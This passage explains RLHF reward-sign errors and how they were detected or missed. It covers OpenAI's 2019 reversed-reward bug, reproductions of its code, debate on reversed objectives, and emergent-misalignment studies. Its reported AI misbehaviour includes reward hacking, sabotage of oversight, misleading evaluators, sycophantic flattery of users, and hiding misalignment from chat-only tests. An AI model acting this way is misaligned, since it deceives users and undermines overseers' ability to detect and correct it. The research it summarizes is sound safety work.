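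The alarm would have to use the reward model's raw score. The average score recorded after the bug reversed it would have risen throughout the run and looked like success. The distance from the base model would have looked normal too, because the double reversal left the penalty working. An alarm for gibberish or excessive distance would have missed this fault, although it would have caught a single reversal of R.

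The validation sets used human labels to compare the policy with the base model, so the reversed sign could not affect this measurement. At the start of a run, the two models are identical, and each should win about half of the time. With 100 labels, chance shifts that figure by about 5 points. A policy that wrote only explicit text would almost never have won, so a rule that stopped training when the policy's win rate fell below 30 percent would have caught it. If the faulty run was online, the system was probably already collecting these labels.

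Testing the code before training would have taken even less work. A programmer can give the reward function two texts with the same probabilities but different scores, and check that the one with the higher score earns more. A second test uses two texts with the same score, and checks that the one whose probability has risen further above the base model's earns less. The double reversal fails the first test and passes the second. Reversing all of R fails both, and reversing only the KL term fails the second. Together, the tests detect every combination in the table of signs, as long as they run on the same code that computes the reward during training. They would not detect a reward model that had learned the preferences backward. That requires a separate check that the model scores the labelers' picks above the texts they rejected.

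## Attempts to rerun the released code

OpenAI published code, trained models and human labels with the 2019 paper, but not the system that produced the copying summarizers. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the public code covers only offline collection and works only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Those summarizers had 774 million parameters and were trained on labels collected online. The release included some of those labels, so anyone who trained the small model on them was using judgments of a larger model's text.

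According to the project's README, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces on its *lm-human-preferences* page, the release has no code for generating labels, so anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment with new labelers had to write that part. OpenAI later marked the project as an archive and warned that the code may no longer work because the company had moved its files from Google's cloud storage to Microsoft's.

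Users later had trouble getting the data. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/lm-human-preferences issues and pull requests* lists reports of a dead link, denied access, and unreachable book and news datasets. The user shuyuthriving asked for the book passages and Reddit training posts, which were no longer available, in *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json* on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. vwxyzjn's *lm-human-preferences* contains a partial copy of the released files, with folders for all four tasks.

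### Music, poetry and a missing period

The writer Gwern Branwen tried the code soon after its release, training GPT-2 on ratings of music and poetry. The code gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a period in the right place, a rule OpenAI had written for English prose. The paper mentions this rule in one sentence, and the README's instructions for running the code omit it. Music written as text has no sentences, so every sample received −1, regardless of the reward model's score.

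The formula for the best policy shows what happens when r is −1 for every text:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\rho(y'\mid x)\,e^{-1/\beta}} = \rho(y\mid x)$$

The constant factor cancels, so the best policy is the base model. Even a reward model that predicted Branwen's taste perfectly would not have influenced the policy.

The program still runs normally when all scores are equal. Hugging Face explains that OpenAI's code takes the differences between the rewards and PPO's running prediction of them, and rescales these to a standard spread in every minibatch. With equal scores, this enlarges whatever small differences remain, such as errors in the prediction, so the policy can keep changing for reasons unrelated to the ratings. A programmer could spot the fault by checking whether the scores vary within a batch.

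The summarization tasks have a similar rule. A summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75 also gets −1.

### The 2023 reproduction

In 2023 Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rewrote OpenAI's code for newer software and published the results in Hugging Face's guide. They also presented the work in Hugging Face's entry to the 2024 blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

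The team first got the original code running so they would have something to compare with. It needed a machine with eight V100 graphics processors, each with 32 gigabytes of memory, which only Amazon offered, at about $31 an hour. OpenAI's text datasets were partly corrupted or lost, so the team replaced them with similar ones. The replacement for BookCorpus has spaces before its commas and periods, unlike most of the text GPT-2 learned from.

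On the style tasks, the new code's learning curves were nearly identical to the original's when both used the same data and settings. This is good evidence that the guide describes the original code correctly. The comparison doesn't test the 88 and 86 percent win rates, because the team compared measurements recorded during training and did not ask new labelers to judge the text. The guide also lists a target distance of 6 nats for both style tasks, while Ziegler and colleagues used 10 for sentiment in the paper's main experiments.

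Several details could have made the reproduced results differ from the originals without causing an error message. For example, the code divides the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature before it computes probabilities. When Huang and colleagues left out this division in an informal test, the policy moved away from the base model faster than expected and performed worse.

They also think they found a bug in OpenAI's code. Eight processes run in parallel with different random seeds for generating text, but they all shuffle the dataset with the same seed. If this makes all eight read the same excerpts in the same order, a batch of 1,024 contains only 128 different excerpts, each repeated eight times. The model would still learn from these less varied batches.

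### Two versions of Adam

The most surprising difference came from Adam, the standard algorithm that turns gradients into changes to a network's parameters. OpenAI's code used TensorFlow and the rewrite used PyTorch, two software libraries that implement Adam slightly differently.

Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square. At update t, the two versions change the parameter by

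$$\text{TensorFlow: } \frac{\alpha\,c_t\,m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{PyTorch: } \frac{\alpha\,c_t\,m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon\sqrt{1-0.999^t}}$$

Here α is the learning rate, c_t is a correction that is the same in both, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. The value 0.999 is the usual setting for how slowly v changes. PyTorch multiplies ε by a factor that starts near zero and approaches one. At the first update the factor is 0.032, so ε is effectively about 32 times smaller than in TensorFlow. After 100 updates it is still about three times smaller, and after a few thousand the two are almost equal.

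The difference matters when gradients are small. With ε and the gradient both at 10⁻⁵, PyTorch's first step is half the learning rate, while TensorFlow's is 3 percent of the learning rate. When the gradient is much larger than ε, both versions take nearly the same step.

Huang and colleagues saved the texts and rewards from an OpenAI run, trained on them with each version, and compared the policies after two epochs. They also wrote a PyTorch version of Adam that follows TensorFlow's formula.

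| After two epochs | OpenAI's code with TensorFlow | PyTorch's Adam | Rewritten Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the earlier policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of updates that PPO had to limit | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest rise in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |
| Largest fall in a token's probability | to 74% | to 40% | to 73% |

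PyTorch's Adam moved the policy about six times as far as TensorFlow's, measured by KL divergence. In full training runs this made little difference for the smallest GPT-2, but the largest one was more sensitive. In one run on the sentiment task, its KL divergence from the base model reached 17.5 nats, almost three times the target. A researcher who copied every setting from OpenAI's code into PyTorch, including Adam's ε, could still have trained a noticeably different model.

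### Summaries that got worse as the reward rose

Huang and colleagues did not attempt a full reproduction of the summarization results. A run took almost four days, which costs nearly $3,000 at Amazon's price, and training was brittle. In the run they describe, the reward went up, but they had difficulty reproducing the "smart copier" behavior that OpenAI had seen in up to 98 percent of summary sentences.

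The ICLR version of the guide from Hugging Face prints three summaries of Reddit posts:

| Subject of the post | What the model wrote | Score | KL term, in nats | Logged total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A card in a trading card game | A short verdict on the card, then an unrelated news story about a jailed family | −0.48 | 11.37 | −0.82 |
| Whether to delete relatives on social media | "We're dating now" again and again | 2.09 | 19.45 | 1.50 |
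| A defeat in a video game | "Kill them." nine times, after one sentence of advice | 0.79 | 10.82 | 0.46 |

Only one summary addresses its post's question, at least at the start, and it has the lowest score. The repeated claim about dating scored about two standard deviations above the base model's average, although the post's writer is pregnant and has been with her partner for four years.

Some features of these texts come from the code. The news story appears after an end-of-document marker because the released code keeps generating until it reaches a fixed length, whereas OpenAI's 2020 code stops at that marker. The rule about line breaks may also have encouraged repetition, because a policy that writes one short line after another almost always has a line break between tokens 55 and 75 and so avoids the −1.

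The KL penalty did little to stop the repetition. At β = 0.03, the 19.45 nats in the second example cost only 0.58 points.

### Was the KL penalty added or subtracted?

The guide's worked example adds the KL term to the score, whereas the paper's equation subtracts it. If OpenAI's code also added it, the policy would have received a bonus for moving away from the base model, which would be an obvious explanation for the degenerate summaries.

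The logged totals show that the training did subtract, so the minus sign is missing only from the explanation. For the first summary, subtracting gives −0.48 − 0.03 × 11.37 = −0.82, the total in the log, while adding would give −0.14. The other two totals also fit subtraction, apart from small rounding differences. The run used the type of machine that only the original code required, so the log probably comes from OpenAI's code and not from the rewrite.

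A description of the controller that adjusts β supports the same conclusion. PyTorch includes a version of the controller based on OpenAI's source file, and the documentation describes a larger β as "pulling the model back towards the reference model". A larger β has this effect only when the code subtracts the β term.

The ICLR version of the guide still has the plus sign and adds a new error. It gives one token's log probability as +3.32, which implies an impossible probability of about 28. Nobody's training failed because of these misprints, but a reader who programmed the formula as printed would get code that runs with the penalty reversed.

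Even a KL term with the correct sign can fail. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, argue that programmers sometimes choose a formula because it estimates the KL divergence well and overlook what it does as a training loss. A simple case is to sample text from the policy and use log(π/ρ) directly as a loss. Its average is exactly the KL divergence, but the average of its gradient over the policy's output is

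$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The logged distance would be correct, but the penalty would, on average, have no effect. OpenAI's code avoids this problem by including the penalty in the reward.

Lambert writes that developers watch the KL curve during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Watching the curve could reveal a reversed or ineffective penalty, but it would probably not have revealed Branwen's problem. When the score is constant, the best policy is the base model, which has a KL distance of zero.

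### What the copying result rests on

The failed summarization run is weak evidence against OpenAI's copying result. If Huang and colleagues used the code as released, their model had less than a sixth as many parameters as the OpenAI model that copied, and their reward model stayed fixed during training. Had labels been collected online, as the model trained, labelers would have seen the repeated lines and rejected them, and the next retraining of the reward model would have lowered the score of such text. OpenAI reports that offline collection performed poorly for summaries.

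The result nevertheless depends on one team's training runs. Ziegler and colleagues found that training on human choices consistently increased copying on both datasets, but all their runs used the same software and labeling company. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (March 2024), a follow-up to the guide, was the first open reproduction of a different result, that OpenAI's 2020 summarizers improved with size. Its models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the paper did not test whether the 2019 setup leads to copying.

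The evidence that labelers preferred copied text is stronger. They also chose lead-3 over the human-written summaries, and those comparisons involved no trained model. A bug in the training code could therefore not have affected these choices, though it could have changed how much the policy copied.

The released labels could show how strong the preference was during training, but no one appears to have published a reanalysis of them. Hugging Face's *Preference datasets*, a collection updated in January 2025, includes the sentiment and descriptiveness labels as training data, with about 6,260 examples each. It does not examine how the labelers chose, and it leaves out the 2019 summarization labels.

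A reanalysis would not require training a model. Each label records a source text, four summaries and the labeler's pick, so a program could find the sets with exactly one copied summary and count how often labelers chose it. At the base model's copying rate on news, 10,000 sets would include about 2,500 of these, enough to measure the pick rate to within about 2 percentage points. A pick rate of 38 percent, which could already have produced the copying model, would be easy to distinguish from the 82 percent expected of a labeler who looked only for accuracy.

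## Reversed objectives after 2019

In June 2020, the LessWrong user Anirandis read OpenAI's account of the reversed reward and asked whether a similar bug in a much more powerful AI could cause a catastrophe worse than extinction, which people on the forum call a hyperexistential catastrophe. The worry is that a single flipped sign could turn an accurate model of human values into an accurate model of what people would hate most. Anirandis had assumed that such an outcome would take a "negative miracle", but OpenAI, a leading AI company, had now made a small version of the mistake.

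One reply in *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* put the probability near zero, because everything else about the system would have to be almost perfect. It argued that if someone reversed the goal of an AI with a wrong idea of human values, the AI would not aim for the opposite of those values. It would do something unrelated, and might kill people to use them as raw material. Anirandis objected that GPT-2 had been bad in exactly the right way. The response was that GPT-2 was far from perfect and its output was nowhere near the worst possible. Both sides had a point, because the text was about as bad as the labelers' standard allowed, but that standard covered only short continuations of stories.

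Another reply was that the developers would switch the system off, "as OpenAI did in fact do", because it would not learn fast enough to stop them. But OpenAI did not stop its run, which continued to the end while the people responsible for it slept.

One participant initially put the probability at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, then lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 because of the switch-off argument. A commenter who had often reversed objectives in experiments put it below one in a million, but only for the case where a system starts with no knowledge, trains on a reversed goal and kills everyone before anybody notices. These estimates cover different events, and none is based on data. Some participants considered even a one-in-a-million risk too high for an outcome this bad. Others compared that reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands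 money by making an absurd threat that the victim can't quite rule out.

Even one of the skeptics expected sign errors to happen again, but with little effect on the world. Another participant thought ordinary checks would keep a system trained on a reversed reward from ending up in control, and doubted that anyone would put a single network trained by reinforcement learning in charge of the economy.

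Gwern Branwen, who had tried OpenAI's code on music, described a different danger in another discussion. A programmer could change the meaning of a database setting without updating every program that reads it, and a system that is already in use and still learning could then start working against its original goal. The system was capable before the mistake, so it wouldn't have to become capable under the reversed goal.

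### Goals that are safe to reverse

The discussions also covered ways to make a reversed goal harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed adding a second, unimportant goal to the one that matters:

$$U = V + W$$

V measures how well things go for people, and W could be minus the number of paperclips in the world. Suppose an AI can use its resources to help people (raising V to 100), torment them (lowering V to −100), or make 1,000 paperclips.

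| The AI maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|
| V + W | Helps people and makes no paperclips |
| −V − W | Makes paperclips |
| −V + W | Torments people |

If the error reverses all of U, the AI earns 1,000 points for paperclips and only 100 for tormenting people. The result would still be a disaster, but not one worse than extinction. Anirandis pointed out that the safeguard fails if the error reverses only V, as in the last row. The 2019 bug had a similarly partial effect, because it reversed the score but left the KL penalty working.

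Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, suggested choosing two excellent outcomes, giving one a value of 1 and the other −1, and giving everything else 0. An AI would then produce an excellent outcome whether it maximized or minimized the value. But someone would first have to describe both outcomes exactly, which is the hard part of the original problem.

Preference training would allow a rough version of Yudkowsky's idea. Developers could train the reward model to score some harmless sentence below everything else, so that a policy trained on the reversed reward would tend to write that sentence. The base model would have to produce the sentence often enough for training to reinforce it.

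### Systems that learn from scratch

The argument that a reversed goal prevents learning is strongest for a system that starts with no abilities, because such a system acquires skills by being rewarded for them. In a video game with a reversed score, the best strategy may be to walk into the first obstacle, so the system fails early and visibly and never learns to play.

Anirandis later asked whether a system with a reversed goal could pretend to be well behaved during training and turn on people afterward. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, thought it could not, because the skills needed for deception take time to learn and the system's bad behavior would be obvious until it had them. He made an exception for an AI with separate modules for capabilities and goals, whose developers added the goal after the capabilities, but he considered that design unlikely.

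Language models have no such modules, but their training happens in a similar order. GPT-2 had learned to write before OpenAI gave it any reward. Later models also gain most of their knowledge first, from training on text, and developers then use rewards to change how they behave. Shah's argument is therefore much less reassuring about a reward reversed late in training. The commenter who gave the one-in-a-million figure made a related exception, thinking that a sign error could matter in an AI that already knew a lot about the world when it received its goal.

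### Capable models with a reversed goal

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, uses generative models to propose new molecules, and normally lowers a molecule's score if software predicts that it is toxic. For a Swiss conference on security threats, Urbina and colleagues at the company deliberately turned this penalty into a reward. They published the result as a warning in 2022.

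The model still produced molecules as readily as before. In less than six hours it proposed tens of thousands of candidates, according to a 2026 review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. They included known chemical weapons and new structures that the software predicted to be even more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them, so the toxicity of the new structures remains a prediction. The review concludes that the experiment shows how easily someone can redirect such a system, and that this is dangerous whether or not these predictions are right.

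The "failure to learn" argument does not apply here because the model could already generate plausible molecules, and that ability remained useful when the researchers reversed only the toxicity part of the objective.

The experiment can't show whether people would notice an accidental reversal, since the team made the change deliberately, but it does suggest that noticing could be difficult. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina calls the experience surreal because it "wasn't any different from something we had done before". Anyone who reads a few lines of explicit text can tell that a story-writing model has gone wrong. But a list of chemical structures looks much the same whether the software is searching for medicines or poisons, so a person would have to check the predicted toxicity. A six-hour run could also finish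 overnight, before anyone checked.

### Reversed labels

In 2019, two reversals were needed to produce fluent bad text, but one mistake is enough with reversed preference labels, as it would be with the minus sign missing from the 2019 paper's formula. If a file lists every rejected text as the winner, the reward model learns −r instead of r, while the KL penalty still keeps the policy's writing fluent. The same mix-up would reverse Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. Its formula also pulls the policy toward the base model, and swapping the two texts doesn't change that.

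Scattered mistakes do much less damage. Suppose labelers pick the better of two texts 80 percent of the time, and a fault then reverses some of their labels at random.

| Labels reversed | Pairs that name the better text as winner | Score advantage of the better text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 25% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 35% | −0.62 |
| All | 20% | −1.39 |

When a quarter of the labels are reversed, the reward model still scores the better text higher. If β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of that text by about 490. The objective reverses only when more than half of the labels are wrong.

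If the wrong labels all belong to one subject, such as medical questions, the reward model can learn reversed preferences for that subject and correct ones for everything else, because it sees the prompt as well as the text. If medical questions make up 2 percent of the data, reversing their labels lowers the share of correctly labeled pairs only from 80 to 78.8 percent, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

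Automatic checks could miss this too. A test on 100 pairs with known answers would contain about two medical ones. The reward model would get both wrong, but these errors would be hard to notice among the 20 or so others it would probably make. Developers would have to test each subject separately to find the fault.

### A grader that rewarded wrong answers

OpenAI has tested what happens when training reverses the goal in a single subject. The test built on a finding from early 2025 by Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o, a much later OpenAI model than GPT-2, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

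Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a reward could have the same effect without any examples to imitate. They used o3-mini, a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Another language model graded the answers. It was instructed to reward accurate answers in one set of runs and inaccurate ones in the other. Each run covered programming, health, law or car maintenance. For programming, the reversed grader rewarded insecure code.

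The team then gave the trained models 44 unrelated prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money or a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical. An answer that only expressed a wish for more power did not count.

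Models trained with the reversed grader became more misaligned as training continued, and the team found significant misalignment in many subjects. Every model except the health one eventually earned close to the maximum reward. Later versions were also less coherent, so the team reported results for the last version of each model with less than 5 percent incoherent answers. Without that limit, some answers might have seemed malicious only because the model was breaking down.

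The effect was strongest in a version of o3-mini without the usual safety training, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only". Safety training therefore gave some protection when the model learned the reversed goal from a reward, but it made no clear difference when the team trained GPT-4o on written examples of bad advice.

In those experiments, the team had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including personal finance, education and mathematics, and paired them with generated right or wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on right answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered the request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, such as the advice never to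 see a doctor. Subtle errors are also harder to see, which is a problem for anyone who relies on people to spot bad training data.

### Why the behavior spread

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the characters, some of them malicious, that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. Rewarding the model for wrong answers about cars makes it more likely to act like a character who gives wrong answers, and so to take on that character's other habits.

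This might take little training. Suppose the model can play a reliable character who is wrong 5 percent of the time or a malicious one who is wrong 90 percent of the time, and the odds of the malicious one start at one in a million. If each wrong answer in training counts as evidence about which character is speaking, it multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18. After five wrong answers, the odds are almost two to one in favor of the malicious character.

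A third character, who is reliable except about cars, would explain the wrong answers equally well. More examples about cars can't distinguish this character from the malicious one, so the result depends on which character was easier for the model to play before the training began. Fiction and online arguments contain many villains but hardly anyone who is honest about everything except cars.

The calculation also predicts what happens with mixed data. Each right answer divides the malicious character's odds by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. The odds grow over time only if the share of wrong answers, f, satisfies

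$$f \ln 18 > (1-f)\ln 9.5, \qquad f > 0.44$$

Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25 percent of the health answers or 75 percent of the code samples were bad. With the invented numbers, the threshold happens to fall between those percentages. Real training is not an exact calculation of odds, but such a calculation would explain why a model can tolerate some bad examples but change character when there are more.

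More direct evidence for the characters comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into simpler patterns. The team searched 2.1 million of these patterns for ones that became stronger after bad training. The most influential one was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the behavior. In their written reasoning, some versions of o3-mini trained with the reversed grader mentioned a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT", or "DAN", a character that users had invented to get around ChatGPT's rules.

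The tool had learned these patterns from GPT-4o's activity on ordinary training text, so they existed before the bad training. The team still needed misaligned models to find out which patterns mattered. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by extracting the persona before any misaligned model exists. It reports that this persona is enough to produce the misalignment, and compares the effect with a matched random control. A reversed reward in one subject may therefore be dangerous mainly because it brings out something the model had already learned.

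### When a faulty reward does not spread

The results are less consistent when a reward is faulty but not reversed. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting a weakness in the test, for example by writing code that passes the checks without solving the problem. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they deceived people more and were more likely to sabotage oversight. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that often cheated, but mainly on tasks similar to those in training.

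Zvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* discusses a study in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, got a worse result. Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training system. Learning to cheat also made the model misaligned in other ways.

The difference may come from what kind of character would earn the reward. Someone who cheats on a test may only want to pass it, but someone who is rewarded only for harmful advice is less likely to have an innocent motive. Anthropic's remedies fit this idea. In one, it told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the misalignment no longer spread to other behavior.

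### Would developers notice?

Developers can keep a promise to switch off a misbehaving system only if someone notices the misbehavior. When the grader is reversed, the training record looks like success, as it would have in 2019. A model whose objective is reversed on only one subject may also work well on everything else for a while, so its developers have less reason to look for a fault than they would if it wrote only explicit text.

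In OpenAI's experiments, questions outside the trained subject revealed the problem only once it was fairly advanced. When 5 percent of the training answers were bad, GPT-4o still scored zero on the misalignment test, although the internal pattern associated with malicious characters had already become noticeably more active. Developers who monitored that pattern could have had an earlier warning, but they would first have to know which pattern to watch.

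Tests can also give false reassurance. In Anthropic's study, ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned on tasks it carried out with tools, so it would have passed tests that consisted only of conversations. Wang and colleagues measured an increase in sabotage of oversight, which is a further problem for the switch-off argument because it affects the monitoring people would rely on.

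Wang and colleagues also found, by accident, a fault that nobody had planted. As a point of comparison, they measured a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI used for internal tests and had trained with a reward for answering every request. It scored 7 percent on the misalignment test before the researchers had given it any bad advice. Among other things, it recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. OpenAI had not known about this behavior. The researchers think it probably came from the model's training, although the reward was not reversed. Further training on harmless text written by people made it worse.

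Once developers know about the damage, much of it may be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 insecure code samples, using secure code for 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples, although the paper gives 120). Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing misaligned answers to 0.5 percent.

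Retraining on health advice did not fully undo the original training, however. The resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and on a broader set of tests some bad behaviors had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. A developer who responded to malicious answers with more good data of a general kind could remove the warning sign without fully correcting the behavior that training had reversed.

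## Rater shortcuts in later systems

A model can learn the wrong thing even when its reward has the right sign, as the 2019 summarizers did when they learned to copy. OpenAI's 2020 summarizers copied far less, but similar shortcuts have appeared since, even where the raters tried hard. Sometimes the reward model gave higher scores for a feature that the raters did not like.

### Evaluators with a time limit

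*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

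For the story questions, the team trained models with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such stories, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The team had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded each program automatically for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own.

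Real people then judged the models' output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Reward used in training | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
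|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct barely more often than before, but people approved of them more often. With the task-specific reward, people judged the answers' correctness less accurately than chance.

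The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the raters' errors. Reading a whole story at an ordinary speed would take about a quarter of an hour, so the readers had to rely largely on the model's argument. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. One passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but failed the first test a student tried.

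Copying made the 2019 summaries accurate, and anyone could detect it by comparing a summary with its source. In this experiment, training instead hid errors from the evaluators looking for them and benefited no one. The evaluators and researchers both wanted correct answers, so a difference in taste can't have caused the problem.

### The missing stories

Part of this evidence has since weakened. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the team had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens before showing them to the model. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the shortened one. A model that answered the other 13 percent perfectly and guessed on the rest would be right only

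$$0.13 + \frac{0.87}{2} \approx 57\%$$

of the time, so its accuracy had little room to improve. The reward models received no story at all, only the question, the two answers and the argument. They could score how persuasive an argument sounded, but had almost no way to tell whether it was true. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, on about 98 percent of the questions.

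They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned in writing before it answered. They also gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they removed most of the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the original model could not learn to answer correctly. Either the newer model or the written reasoning stopped the decline, but they did not test which.

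Wen's team defends the design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They argue that a reward model without the story is a realistic supervisor, because real people with little time can't check long documents either. They add that popular training software often truncates text. The first argument is partly reasonable, since the evaluators had no time to read the stories, but it justifies only a reward model that can't see the story. A company would rarely ask a model to answer questions about a document that the model hasn't seen. The 2024 paper mentions neither limitation.

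Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether readers would still misjudge the repaired model's wrong answers. The programming result has held up better. The code truncated about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect.

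### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

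OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

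An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a plain one, while user ratings score it 1 point higher. If user ratings have weight w in the total, flattery's advantage is

$$A(w) = -0.5\,(1-w) + w$$

Let 10 percent of the model's answers be flattering before this training, and let β, the strength of the KL penalty, be 0.1.

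| Weight of user ratings | Advantage of flattery | Flattering answers under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | −0.05 | 6% |
| 0.4 | +0.10 | 23% |

If either of two changes alone raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.3, flattery stays rarer than it was before training, and that change would pass a test on its own, but the two changes together more than double the rate of flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights or the results of training without the new signal, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

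Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company's pre-release tests did not include one for it. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

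In 2019 the researchers had distrusted the labelers' votes for copied summaries. In 2025 OpenAI trusted its users' votes over its testers.

The users who rated the answers weren't necessarily trying to save effort, as the 2019 labelers may have been. A person can press thumbs-up because they sincerely enjoy a flattering answer. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That enjoyment was a poorer benefit than the accuracy of a copied summary, because flattery could also make a bad decision feel right. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, and anyone looking for it could see it in the answers.

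### Features that reward models overvalue

A reward model can also favor something that people don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of AI-written answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

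The team compared these votes with the preferences of four openly available reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of the pairs. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 percent of the time on lists, because people liked lists too. The commercial models chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

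The human choices in the reward models' training data contained only slight preferences for some of these features. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when just one answer used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. If a reward model attributes that whole difference to the jargon, it learns a score gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18$$

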